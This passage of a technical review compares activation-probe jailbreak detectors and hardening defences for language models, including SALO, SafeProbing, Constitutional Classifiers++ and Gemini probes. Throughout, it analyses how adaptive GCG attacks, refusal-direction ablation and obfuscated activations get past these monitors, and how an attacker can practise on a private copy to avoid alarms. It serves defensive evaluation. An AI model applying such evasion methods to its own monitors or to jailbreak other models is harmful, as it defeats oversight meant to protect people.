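SALO's advantage over the probe is clearest on Mistral-7B, where it caught 98.8% of AutoDAN prompts and the probe caught 32.0%. SALO caught at least 85% of the prompts from every attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two detectors performed similarly, and the probe did slightly better on AutoDAN.

According to the paper's text, SALO beat the probe on GCG by up to 75%, with Mistral as the named example. The paper's table lists 96.5% for SALO and 71.0% for the probe on that model, a gap of 25.5 points, and the gaps for the other two models are smaller. The 75 may be a misprint for 25.

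The GCG result on Llama-3.1-8B also matters less in practice than the 21.2-point gap suggests. Only 11.7% of those prompts obtained a harmful answer without a detector, so the ASR could not exceed 11.7% with either detector. The paper doesn't report how many of the successful prompts each detector missed. The practical benefit is clear on Mistral-7B, where 55.4% of the GCG prompts succeeded without a detector and SALO missed only 3.5% of all GCG prompts.

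Hu and colleagues also tested a more direct monitor, which projects the last-token activation onto a refusal direction. It caught 0.4% of GCG prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen2.5-7B. The GCG suffixes can't be the only reason for these low rates, because on Llama the monitor also caught just 13.3% of plain harmful requests. It separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well on XSTest, with an AUROC of 0.90, but the threshold from XSTest worked badly on the other harmful requests.

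The choice of layers had only a moderate effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG detection was 86.3% with layers 5 to 18 and 79.8% with layers 3 to 12. Hu and colleagues don't know whether the same relative depth would work in models with 70 billion or more parameters.

### Why a suffix can still lower the score

GCG suffixes lowered SALO's detection rate from 98.3% to 85.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.0% to 88.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. If a suffix can't change the request's activations, SALO should catch GCG prompts about as often as the plain requests. Prefilled openings, which also come after the request, did not lower detection at all.

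The score can drop this way because some of the weights $w_k$ can be negative, so raising a filter's maximum can lower the score. Adding tokens never lowers a filter's maximum, unless that maximum came from a position where the filter extended past the end of the request. Suppose one filter responds to harmful content with a weight of 1 and another responds to harmless content with a weight of -1. For a harmful request with maxima of 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 2 and the score is 0.88. If added text raises the second maximum to 4, the sum drops to -1 and the score to 0.27, even though the first maximum is still 3.

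Forcing all the weights to be zero or positive would largely prevent this, but it could cause more false alarms on long harmless prompts, where each filter has more chances to respond. Hu and colleagues do not report a version of SALO with this constraint.

### An attacker who knows the detector

Hu and colleagues ran the adaptive test on 70 harmful requests. The attacker had the weights of both Qwen2.5-7B and SALO and knew the detection threshold.

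| Attack | Flagged by SALO | Harmful answer obtained | Harmful answer and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GCG | 98.6% | 25.7% | 1.4% |
| Adaptive GCG | 84.3% | 7.0% | 1.4% |

The paper reports a 7% success rate for the attack, but this includes prompts that SALO flagged. Without them, the rate is 1.4%, or one request out of 70. That request asked for a review of a product the user had never tried, which is dishonest but poses little danger.

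This attack produced far fewer harmful answers than the standard version, although an attacker who knows the defense should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Hu and colleagues set it to favor avoiding detection over getting a harmful answer, and they tried only one setting of that balance. They also stopped after 50 search steps, whereas the attacks on RTV needed about 515 on average. A more balanced or longer attack might succeed more often. Even this attack's success rate could be as high as about 8%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for one success in 70.

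Eleven prompts escaped detection, but ten of them did not obtain a harmful answer. The researchers argue that this is because an attacker can't suppress the refusal trajectory without destroying the prompt's harmful meaning. In their main example, the added text made the model respond to a programming term instead of the request.

This explanation conflicts with the paper's own argument about attention. The original request was still in the prompt, and the added suffix couldn't change its activations, but the detector's score still fell. Avoiding detection therefore did not require erasing the earlier signal. A confused answer shows that this suffix distracted the model, but another suffix might lower the score without distracting it.

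### Requests the model can't interpret

SALO depends on the model recognizing harmful content. Hu and colleagues warn that encoded text, such as a request in Base64, may not produce the pattern SALO detects if the model can't decode it. They give no detection rates for such inputs and recommend decoding or filtering them before they reach the model.

A model is unlikely to give a useful harmful answer to a request it can't decode. Disguises such as CodeAttack are more dangerous because the model seems able to follow the request without recognizing it as harmful. Hu and colleagues did not test SALO against CodeAttack or PAIR, but their code is public, so other researchers can run both tests.

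## Monitoring while the answer is being written

RTV and SALO read only the prompt, so they have little to detect when a harmful request produces little or no harm signal in the model. A monitor that scores each token of the answer has more chances to detect harm, because the signal often returns once the model is writing. It can also stop an answer midway. But it makes hundreds of decisions per answer, and any of them can be a false alarm.

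Reading the answer also helps catch harm that is hard to detect from the request or the answer alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past an earlier Anthropic system that checked prompts and answers separately. Some of the harmful answers looked innocent to a classifier that read only the answer. A classifier that read both together had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, although the researchers found only two in it. A probe on the answer's activations has the same advantage and needs almost no extra compute, because attention has already brought information from the prompt into those activations.

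### How false alarms add up

The simplest policy, which *FreoStream* (2026) defines formally, is to judge every new token in light of the prompt and the answer so far, and to block the answer at the first token judged unsafe. If each token of a harmless answer has a probability $p$ of causing a false alarm, and the tokens are independent, the probability of at least one alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

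With $p$ = 0.1% and 500 tokens, the monitor would interrupt 39% of harmless answers, even though 0.1% would be a low error rate for a single decision. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need an error rate of 0.002% per token.

In practice, neighboring tokens share a topic and most of their context, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If the same 0.1% of tokens caused alarms in runs of 10, a 500-token answer would contain 0.05 runs on average, and only about 5% of answers would trigger an alarm. The per-token rate is therefore a poor guide to how often users would be interrupted. Developers have to measure false alarms on whole answers of the length the service produces.

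A monitor can also reduce false alarms by checking less often. *SentGuard* (2026) checks the answer after each sentence. A 500-token answer with 20 tokens per sentence needs 25 checks, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check gives about a 2.5% chance of a false alarm over the whole answer. The model writes the next sentence while the guard checks the current one. The user sees only sentences that have passed, whereas a monitor that stops an answer midway may do so after the user has already read the harmful part.

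### Requiring more than one high score

Another option is to keep scoring every token but wait for more evidence. For 500 independent tokens with a 0.1% error rate each, the rules compare as follows:

| The monitor stops the answer after | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|
| One high score | 39% |
| Two high scores anywhere | 9% |
| Three high scores anywhere | 1.4% |
| Two high scores in a row | 0.05% |

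The last rule looks best, but it depends most on false alarms being independent of each other. If they come in runs of 10, nearly every run contains two high scores in a row, and the rule still stops about 5% of harmless answers.

Averaging over a window uses all the scores, including moderately high ones. Suppose the scores on harmless text have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful text raises the mean to 2. A threshold of 3.09 on single tokens gives the 0.1% error rate but catches only 14% of harmful tokens. The average of 16 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a threshold of 1.25 is five standard deviations above the harmless mean. Fewer than 0.02% of harmless 500-token answers would cross that threshold, and a window full of harmful text almost always would.

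Averaging delays detection. When harmful text begins, the window still contains harmless tokens, so the expected average after $k$ harmful tokens is $2k/16$, which reaches 1.25 at the tenth token. A harmful passage of five tokens raises the average to only about 0.63, so the monitor would usually miss it. Averaging also helps less when the scores are correlated, and it would not help at all if all 16 rose and fell together.

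An alarm can also come too early. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares where three monitors stopped an answer with the first harmful token, which human annotators had marked in 300 responses. Two monitors trained on token-level labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to stop before that token, and the paper attributes this to overreacting to keywords. That is plausible, but these answers did turn harmful, so the monitors may instead have correctly predicted the harm. Only a test on harmless answers with the same keywords could separate the two explanations.

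### Reading refusal, harm or a mismatch

A probe for recognized harm is the most direct choice, since its score should rise when the answer becomes harmful. The score may also rise when the model explains a refusal or gives safety advice. Stopping safety advice is the more damaging mistake, since little is lost when a refusal is cut short.

A refusal probe is harder to use on an answer because a low score is normal whenever the model is helping, whether or not the request is harmful. A high score is informative only if the model is complying anyway. Chua and colleagues found strong refusal signals in answers to successful DAN and PAIR prompts, so a monitor might detect those attacks. But it would have to distinguish these answers from actual refusals, and the researchers did not measure detection or false-alarm rates.

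The third option is to look for a harm signal without a refusal signal, which would avoid flagging refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, a DAN prompt shows this pattern, but both signals are strong in the answer that follows. The monitor could therefore detect DAN at the prompt but miss it once the answer began. CodeAttack would be even harder to detect, because its prompts suppress both signals and its answers show only weaker versions of them.

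A mismatch monitor for this model would also have to read the late layers, because harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart in the middle ones.

### SafeProbing: the likelihood of a disclaimer

Models sometimes follow a harmful answer with a warning that the content is illegal. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this tendency to detect when a model recognizes that its answer is harmful, without examining its activations. Their method, SafeProbing, pauses at randomly chosen points in the answer, appends "Note that this is", and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". The user never sees the added words.

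The score is the average negative log probability of the expected phrase's tokens $d_1, \dots, d_m$, given the prompt $x$, the answer so far $y_{\le t}$ and the added words $s$:

$$L_t = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(d_i \mid x, y_{\le t}, s, d_{<i})$$

A low score means the disclaimer is a likely continuation of the answer. If the score falls below 2.0 (a typical probability of about 14% per token) at any check, SafeProbing stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. In one example, an answer about identity theft scored 4.37 after its introduction, 0.16 once it became harmful, and 5.29 after a closing remark about protecting people from such crimes.

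This explains why checking only the finished answer can fail. It also complicates an assumption in *Kelp* (2025), another monitor that scores answers as the model writes them. *Kelp* trains its harm score not to fall once it has risen, on the grounds that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever follows. This rule is sensible for blocking, but the model's internal representation of the text can evidently change within a few sentences.

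Zhao, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to separate the scores further, using 600 labeled answers from a safety dataset and 300 additional harmless examples, 100 of which were refusals. The tuned copy should therefore assign the disclaimer a low probability after a refusal and a high one after harmful compliance. This comes close to detecting a mismatch, although the method never measures refusal itself. The original model writes the answer and the tuned copy checks it, so the training can't lower the quality of the answers.

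The table shows the percentage of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B that ended in a safe output, for three prompt-based attacks and different numbers of checks. The percentages include requests the model refused by itself.

| Points checked | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM | DRA | Time relative to no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 20.4 | 5.6 | 1.00 |
| End of the answer only | 28.8 | 33.1 | 61.5 | – |
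| 5% of tokens | 93.1 | 81.5 | 93.3 | 1.12 |
| 20% of tokens | 96.0 | 87.9 | 95.6 | 1.48 |

Checking during the answer made a large difference here, but the benefit varies by model. On Mistral-7B, a single check at the end already gave 76 to 91%. Checking 5% of tokens works nearly as well as checking 20% because most harmful answers are long. At 5%, 20 harmful tokens have a 36% chance of passing unchecked, but 100 harmful tokens have less than a 1% chance.

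When it checked 20% of tokens, SafeProbing produced safe outputs for an average of 95.1% of requests on Qwen2.5-7B and 98.2% on Mistral-7B across seven attacks. It wrongly stopped 18 harmless XSTest requests on Qwen and 11 on Mistral, or 7.2% and 4.4% if the test used all 250 harmless requests in XSTest. The fine-tuning mainly reduced these errors. With a looser threshold, the untuned Qwen model matched the tuned model's average of 93.1% on the three attacks in the table, but it stopped 38 harmless requests.

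The version that checks 5% of tokens adds 0.64 seconds per answer, and the version behind the main results adds 2.58 seconds. SelfEval, a baseline in which the model reviews its own finished answer, adds 1.60 seconds. The paper's claim to add less time than existing detectors is therefore true of the 5% version but not of the one behind the main results. SelfEval was less effective on Qwen, at 80.1%, but reached 93.6% on Mistral.

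SafeProbing also depends heavily on the exact wording of the disclaimer it scores. On the same harmful answers from AutoDAN, "illegal and unethical" had an average score of 0.58, whereas "not allowed and harmful" averaged 4.39, far above the threshold. The score measures how natural one particular disclaimer would be, so models that tend to phrase disclaimers differently may need different words. Results were weaker on some other models, with 75% of outputs safe against DRA on Llama-3.1-8B and 61% on GLM-4-9B. The attacks were static, and the PAIR prompts came from attacks on Vicuna, not on the models under test.

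### Constitutional Classifiers++: a probe on every token

For Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of all layers to detect content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe detects this harmful content rather than refusal, and it is not meant to detect other kinds of harm.

Each training label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to score every token. This causes a problem when a harmful and a harmless conversation begin the same way. The shared opening gets both labels, so ordinary training would push its score toward 50%, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

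Two changes address this. The first is to average the probe's raw score $z$ over 16 tokens, so that one spike can't flag a whole answer:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

The second is to give each position a weight that grows with its score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Here $y$ is the conversation's label and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, which is large when the score disagrees with the label. Suppose the averaged scores at three positions are -4, -4 and 3. If the conversation is harmful, equal weights would give a loss of 2.7, nearly all of it from the two low scores. The weights above give a loss of 0.06, because almost all the weight is on the third position, where the score matches the label. If the conversation is harmless, the loss is 1.0 with equal weights and 3.0 with the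 weights above. The new weights therefore allow low scores until harm appears but heavily penalize a single confident false alarm, which suits a monitor that stops the answer at the first alarm.

Removing either change made the probe worse in tests on about 7,000 conversations from human attackers. With both changes and all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had a similar result. But the test counted an attack as stopped even if the alarm came after harmful text had appeared, so the real success rate could be higher. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

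When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window. Each new average mixes the latest score with the previous average, so the system has to store only one number:

$$a_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\, a_{t-1}$$

The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Separate guard models can also be slow. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn, depending on the guard model.

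In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, an alarm from the probe doesn't stop the answer. It calls in the Haiku classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted sum of the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The first stage can raise many more false alarms when a second stage checks what it flags. Anthropic measured the system from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated cases. To reach 0.05% on its own, the probe could raise only one false alarm per million tokens, assuming answers of 500 independent tokens.

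Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% flag rate with 0.38% for an earlier published system. The improvement is smaller among the systems tested in the paper, where the previous generation flagged 0.073%. A version with two separate classifiers and no probe flagged slightly less, 0.036%. The probe's clearer benefit is that it reduces computation to about an eighth of what that version needs. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how much delay users would notice.

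In 1,736 hours of human testing and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. With only one case, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028, above the previous generation's rate. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the new system is harder to break.

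### Gemini's probes and very long inputs

Google DeepMind's probes also detect harmful content, specifically requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. They tested probes only on inputs, not on whether a probe could flag an answer partway through. The study is still the best evidence on how to combine token scores, because its longest inputs contained about a million tokens and gave the probes far more chances to make a mistake than any answer would.

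Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes only on short prompts and set their thresholds on short prompts. The table shows the probes' results on very long prompts.

| Classifier | How it combines tokens | Harmless inputs flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe | Highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | Learned weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% |
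| Attention probe | Highest single-token scores | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reads the text as a separate classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% |

As with SALO, averaging scores over the whole input hides a short harmful request, but here taking the highest single score let stray spikes trigger false alarms. The best compromise was to average the scores within each short window and take the highest average. A monitor applies the same rule when it averages the scores of the last few tokens and stops the answer at the first alarm.

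The longer the text, the lower the false-alarm rate per token must be. The harmless inputs behind the 13.6% figure averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so if false alarms occur independently across tokens, the rate is about one in six million tokens. At that rate, the same probe would almost never raise a false alarm on a 500-token answer. Long chains of reasoning written before an answer fall between these two lengths, and a threshold that works for short answers may not work for them.

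The rolling probe did less well on disguised requests. It missed 42.5% of prompts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden the attack inside a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of them. As at Anthropic, combining the two gave the best results. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, though with wide error bars.

### Refusal signals in reasoning models

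No published system appears to monitor the refusal direction alone throughout an answer. Apart from those of Chua and colleagues, the closest measurements come from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

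In models that often complied with harmful requests, the refusal score rose at first, then stayed high for most of the reasoning. It dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning just before the answer. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Before the drop, these models' scores were similar to those of safer models in the same family. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop, and in some cases the score rose at the end.

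The high scores may not represent a tendency to refuse. Yin, Leong and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples of refusals to harmful requests and ordinary answers from harmless conversations, so it could succeed by detecting either refusal or harmful content. They also trained it only on the final token of each sequence, which makes its readings less reliable in the middle of the reasoning than at the end. The model may detect harm throughout its reasoning without ever settling on a refusal.

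The evidence for the drop itself is stronger, because the researchers could reverse it. They identified attention heads that lower the refusal score at the end of the reasoning. Switching off 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

Yin, Leong and colleagues used the size of the drop to choose training data, not to monitor answers. For each example, they subtracted the score at the end of the reasoning from the earlier high level:

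$$\text{MS} = I_{\text{plateau}} - I_{\text{end}}$$

They then fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA, this reduced the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, a set of direct harmful requests, from 32.0% to 5.0%. Training on all the examples reduced it to 2.5%.

The same number could serve as a monitor. Scores should stay low for a harmless request and high for one the model is about to refuse, so both would give a small difference. A score that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 would give a difference of 0.7, a sign that the model had detected the harm but was about to comply. The system would need to check the difference only once, at the end of the reasoning, before the user has seen any of the answer. But the paper defines the earlier level as an average in one place and as a maximum in another. The average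 would be safer for a monitor, because one stray spike in thousands of reasoning tokens could raise the maximum. The monitor would also need to be tested for false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a model may lean toward refusing at first and then correctly help.

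## How the defenses fare against an attacker who knows them

The published attack success rates against these defenses come from attackers with very different knowledge, access and time. Some reused prompts written before the defense existed, while others had the model's weights and the detector's exact threshold. A low success rate is weak evidence that a defense works if the attacker never tried to get around it.

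### What each test allowed

The table lists the main tests behind each defense's results. For the four monitors at the bottom, the last column counts only harmful answers that got past the monitor.

| Defense | What the attacker knew | Access | Budget | Who ran the test | Residual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | The model; for ablation, its refusal direction | Gradients; activations | Default GCG settings; one direction removed | Its developers | GCG 12–17%; ablation 10–21% |
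| DeepRefusal | The defended model's refusal direction | Activations | One direction removed | Xie and colleagues; Coalson and Hong | Up to 36.9%; up to 37.5% |
| HARC | Nothing about the defense | Prompts only | Four published attacks, 100 requests each | Its developers | Harm score 0.06–0.15 (not an ASR) |
| SafeProbing | Nothing about the defense | Prompts only | Seven published attacks | Its developers | 2–5% on the two main models |
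| JBShield | The model and the detector | Gradients | Up to 600 search steps, 40 on average | Derya and Sunar | Up to 53.4% |
| RTV | The model, the detector and its threshold | Gradients | Up to 600 steps, 515 on average | Its developers | 7% |
| SALO | The model, the detector and its threshold | Gradients | 50 steps | Its developers | 1.4% |

These numbers can't be used to rank the defenses because they come from different tests. HARC's low score comes from one of the easiest tests in the table, and DeepRefusal's 37% comes from an attack that ordinary users of a hosted model couldn't run.

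Results also depend on who runs the test. JBShield's developers reported a 0% success rate for adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B, but outsiders later reached 53.4% on the same model. ReFAT also did badly in an outside test. When Brugere and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B, they measured a harm score of 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.80 without it.

The outside testers were all promoting their own defenses, so they had a reason to make the older ones look weak. A working attack on a faithful copy of a defense is still good evidence, whoever finds it. The motive matters more when the testers have to rebuild the defense themselves, as they did with ReFAT, because an attack would also work on a poor copy.

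### Why static results overstate robustness

An attacker who knows the defense can still use every published attack. The best available attack therefore succeeds at least as often as any static one:

$$\max_{a} \text{ASR}(a) \;\ge\; \text{ASR}(a_{\text{static}})$$

A static result is only a lower limit on what an informed attacker can achieve. For example, none of the prompts that Derya and Sunar had written against JBShield got past RTV at its 5% false positive setting, but 7% of the attacks written against RTV did. Informed attackers did far better against HiddenDetect, succeeding on 78 to 90% of requests.

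Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that informed attackers can also evade many other kinds of activation monitor, including probes that reliably catch ordinary jailbreaks. According to Derya and Sunar, Schwinn and Geisler found that CircuitBreaker failed completely under a stronger test than its developers had used. Larger studies of adaptive attacks in 2025 and 2026 found similar failures in other defenses.

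Reading more of the model's activations and retraining the monitor on successful attacks both seem weak as repairs. Derya and Sunar point out that attackers have evaded detectors that read thousands of raw values, so they don't attribute RTV's resistance merely to its taking 15 readings. Bailey and colleagues retrained a monitor on successful attacks for more than 70 rounds, and the attacker still got past it each time.

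Hu and colleagues' adaptive attack on SALO obtained fewer harmful answers than the standard attack, and no more of them went unflagged. By the same inequality, it was not close to the best attack available.

### Two different 7% figures

The papers on RTV and SALO both report a 7% success rate for the adaptive attack, but only SALO's figure includes harmful answers that the detector flagged. Without them, SALO's rate is 1.4%.

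Even 7% and 1.4% are not directly comparable. The attacks on SALO stopped after 50 steps. Successful attacks on RTV took 181 steps on average, so the same limit would probably have stopped some of them before they succeeded. The detectors also ran on different models and at different thresholds. RTV's threshold was set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, both harmless and harmful, while SALO's flagged 10% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. With 100 requests in one test and 70 in the other, the confidence intervals overlap.

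### What happens over repeated attempts

The chance of at least one successful attack grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks. If each attempt independently succeeds 7% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 52%, because $0.93^{10}$ is about 0.48.

Attempts at the same request may not be independent, because some requests are easier than others. The 7% is an average over requests, and different mixtures with the same average give very different results:

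| Chance of success per attempt | Requests answered after 1 attempt | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7% for every request | 7% | 52% |
| 14% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 7% | 39% |
| 100% for 7% of requests, 0% for the rest | 7% | 7% |

RTV may be closer to the last row than the first, since the successful searches ended early and most of the others used all 600 steps. But a real attacker could also reword a difficult request.

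The 52% chance of success assumes ten independent attempts and the same success rate for every request. It would be lower if the rate varied between requests, but an attacker who adjusts each attempt based on the last one may do better.

The calculation also changes if the attacker doesn't care which request succeeds. An attacker who tried ten different requests, drawn at random from a large set like the one in the test, would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in each of the three rows. A service therefore needs to know whether it is trying to withhold one particular piece of information or prevent any harmful answer.

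If each independent attempt has a 7% chance of success, an attacker fails about 13 times on average before the first success. In the RTV tests, every failed prompt triggered the detector, so on a live service the attacker would set off about 13 alarms, enough for the service to limit or suspend the account. An attacker with a private copy of the model and detector can avoid these alarms by searching on the copy and submitting only the prompts that work.

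### Replies to the adaptive results

Defenders can reply that most attackers have less access than these tests assume. Users of a hosted model usually can't see its weights, its activations or the monitor's score. Bailey and colleagues found that attackers limited to ordinary text partly evaded every probe, but had less success than attackers who could alter the model's input vectors directly. Even the text-only attackers could see the probe's output, which a hosted service can keep secret.

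A hosted service can make its defenses harder to break by keeping the model and detector private. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, where about 198,000 human attempts uncovered one serious vulnerability. But a service loses much of this advantage if it runs an open-weight model with a published detector, because attackers can practice on their own copy.

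People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out the monitor. Only changes to the weights can protect such a model, so the relevant tests are removing the refusal direction and training the model further. HARC gives little protection here, since training on about 160 harmful examples undoes it.

Another reply is that evading a monitor can make the model's answer worse. Bailey and colleagues found that when a model wrote SQL database queries, a difficult task, evasion made its code wrong more often. For ordinary harmful requests, however, they could often reduce a probe's detection rate from 100% to 0% and still jailbreak the model 90% of the time.

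The two adaptive tests of monitors also give conflicting evidence. Only one of the 11 prompts that evaded SALO (9%) obtained a harmful answer, as did about four of the 59 flagged prompts (7%), so the attack produced few harmful answers whether or not it evaded the detector. In the two adaptive attacks on RTV, all 11 prompts that escaped detection obtained a harmful answer. Evading a monitor may well make an attack less effective when the harm requires long and precise technical work, but there is little sign of this for simpler requests.

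### Putting a monitor on a hardened model

A developer can also combine the two kinds of defense, so that an attack has to get a harmful answer from a hardened model and avoid the monitor too. The combined success rate is

$$P(\text{harmful}) \times P(\text{unflagged} \mid \text{harmful})$$

The second factor is the monitor's miss rate on the attacks that beat the model, which can be much higher than its miss rate on all attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG obtained a harmful answer in 11.7% of cases, and SALO missed 14.6% of all GCG prompts. If the two failures were independent, 1.7% of attacks would beat both the model and SALO. If SALO missed every prompt that beat the model, the rate would stay at 11.7%.

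There are reasons to expect the failures to overlap. CodeAttack prompts produce only weak signals of harm or refusal, which makes both HARC and any monitor that reads those signals less effective. Bailey and colleagues also examined models hardened with CircuitBreaker and LAT, and linked the remaining failures to the same kind of harmless-looking activations that evade monitors.

Most of the available evidence on combining defenses comes from pairing two detectors. Anthropic and Google both had good results from pairing a probe that takes little compute with a separate classifier. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a filter for improbable text caught every GCG prompt on all three models, while SALO caught 85 to 97%. On AutoDAN, whose prompts read naturally, the filter caught between 0 and 67%, and SALO caught at least 98.8%. Each detector caught prompts that the other missed, but these attacks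 were static. An informed attacker could try to write fluent text that also evades SALO, and nobody has reported how hard that is.

No one appears to have published a test that runs a refusal-direction monitor on a model trained with ReFAT, DeepRefusal or HARC and attacks both together. Hu and colleagues recommend layered defenses but don't measure such a combination.

### How hardening changes what the monitor reads

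A monitor calibrated on the original model may not work on the hardened one, because training can move, strengthen or remove its signal.

HARC strengthens the signal for some attacks, since Chua and colleagues found that it moves the model's representations of DAN and PAIR prompts toward those of ordinary harmful requests. This should help a monitor that looks for harm, but it would hurt one that looks for harm without refusal, because the mismatch between harm and refusal largely disappears in DAN prompts. RTV ignores prompts that resemble ordinary harmful requests, so it would probably miss any such prompt that still jailbroke the HARC model.

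INSEP, the defense that Brugere and colleagues propose, does the opposite. It fine-tunes the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, which leaves an attacker with little to find and remove. Other parts of the loss keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For the projections $p$ of harmful requests $U$ and harmless requests $S$ onto the direction, training reduces

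$$d = \frac{(\operatorname{mean}_U p - \operatorname{mean}_S p)^2}{\operatorname{var}_U p + \operatorname{var}_S p}$$

The same number, $d$, determines how well a monitor on that direction can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If the projections follow normal distributions and harmful requests have the higher mean, the monitor's AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt{d})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Suppose harmful requests average 3 along the direction and harmless ones average 1, each with a variance of 0.5. Then $d$ is 4 and the AUROC is 0.98. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 1.9, $d$ falls to 0.04 and the AUROC falls to 0.58, barely better than guessing.

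This loss doesn't matter for open-weight models, which INSEP is intended for, because their users can run the model without the monitor anyway. But if a hosted service used both INSEP and a refusal-direction monitor, hardening the model could disable the monitor. A monitor that reads other parts of the activations might still work, since the model must represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests somewhere in order to refuse.

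Hardening a model can also create a new signal in its activations. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) computes a direction at each layer by averaging the differences between a hardened reasoning model's activations and the original model's. Adding this direction to the original model made it refuse more jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the hardened model gradually restored compliance. Adding it at moderate strength caused few refusals of harmless prompts, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of them. A monitor could perhaps read this direction, but an attacker with access to activations could also remove it.

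Xie and colleagues' results for CircuitBreaker show that recomputing the refusal direction after training isn't always enough. On Llama-3-8B, removing the original model's direction did far more damage than removing the new one (48.0% compared with 1.2%), whereas on Llama-2-7B removing the new direction did more. The direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests after training may no longer be the one that controls refusal. A tester should therefore try removing each direction, and a developer should recalibrate the monitor on the finished model and measure its detection again.

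Bailey and colleagues also explored training a model to be easier to monitor. They present this as a preliminary case study, but it addresses the conflict directly, because the training would preserve the signal the monitor depends on.

### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would base the attacker's access on the model's intended use. For a hosted model, the attacker should be able to send many prompts and learn from the replies, and a second test should assume that the weights and the monitor have leaked. For an open-weight model, the attacker should be able to edit the weights, continue training and prefill answers. Outsiders should run the attacks on the developers' own trained model to avoid the doubts about the ReFAT copies.

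An evaluation should also let the attacker choose the best method. Brugere and colleagues report both the average harm over five attacks and the harm from the worst one, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. On Qwen2.5-7B, LAT lowered the average harm score from 0.50 to 0.35, but its highest score was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for the undefended model. LAT therefore gave no protection against an attacker who picked the most effective of the five methods. INSEP's highest score was 0.17, but its developers did not test an attacker who optimizes a new direction against the finished model.

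Testers should increase the attacker's budget until the success rate stops rising, and report the rate after one attempt and after many. They should also confirm that the adaptive attack does at least as well as static attacks. For a monitor, they should count answers that are harmful and unflagged, with the monitor's threshold chosen on separate harmless traffic.

To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds on fewer than 1% of requests, testers need about 300 requests with no successes, several times as many as Hu and colleagues used. Training the defense more than once also matters, because results can vary by chance in both training and the attack. Brugere and colleagues measured the two separately by training each defense three times and repeating three of the attacks three times on each version.

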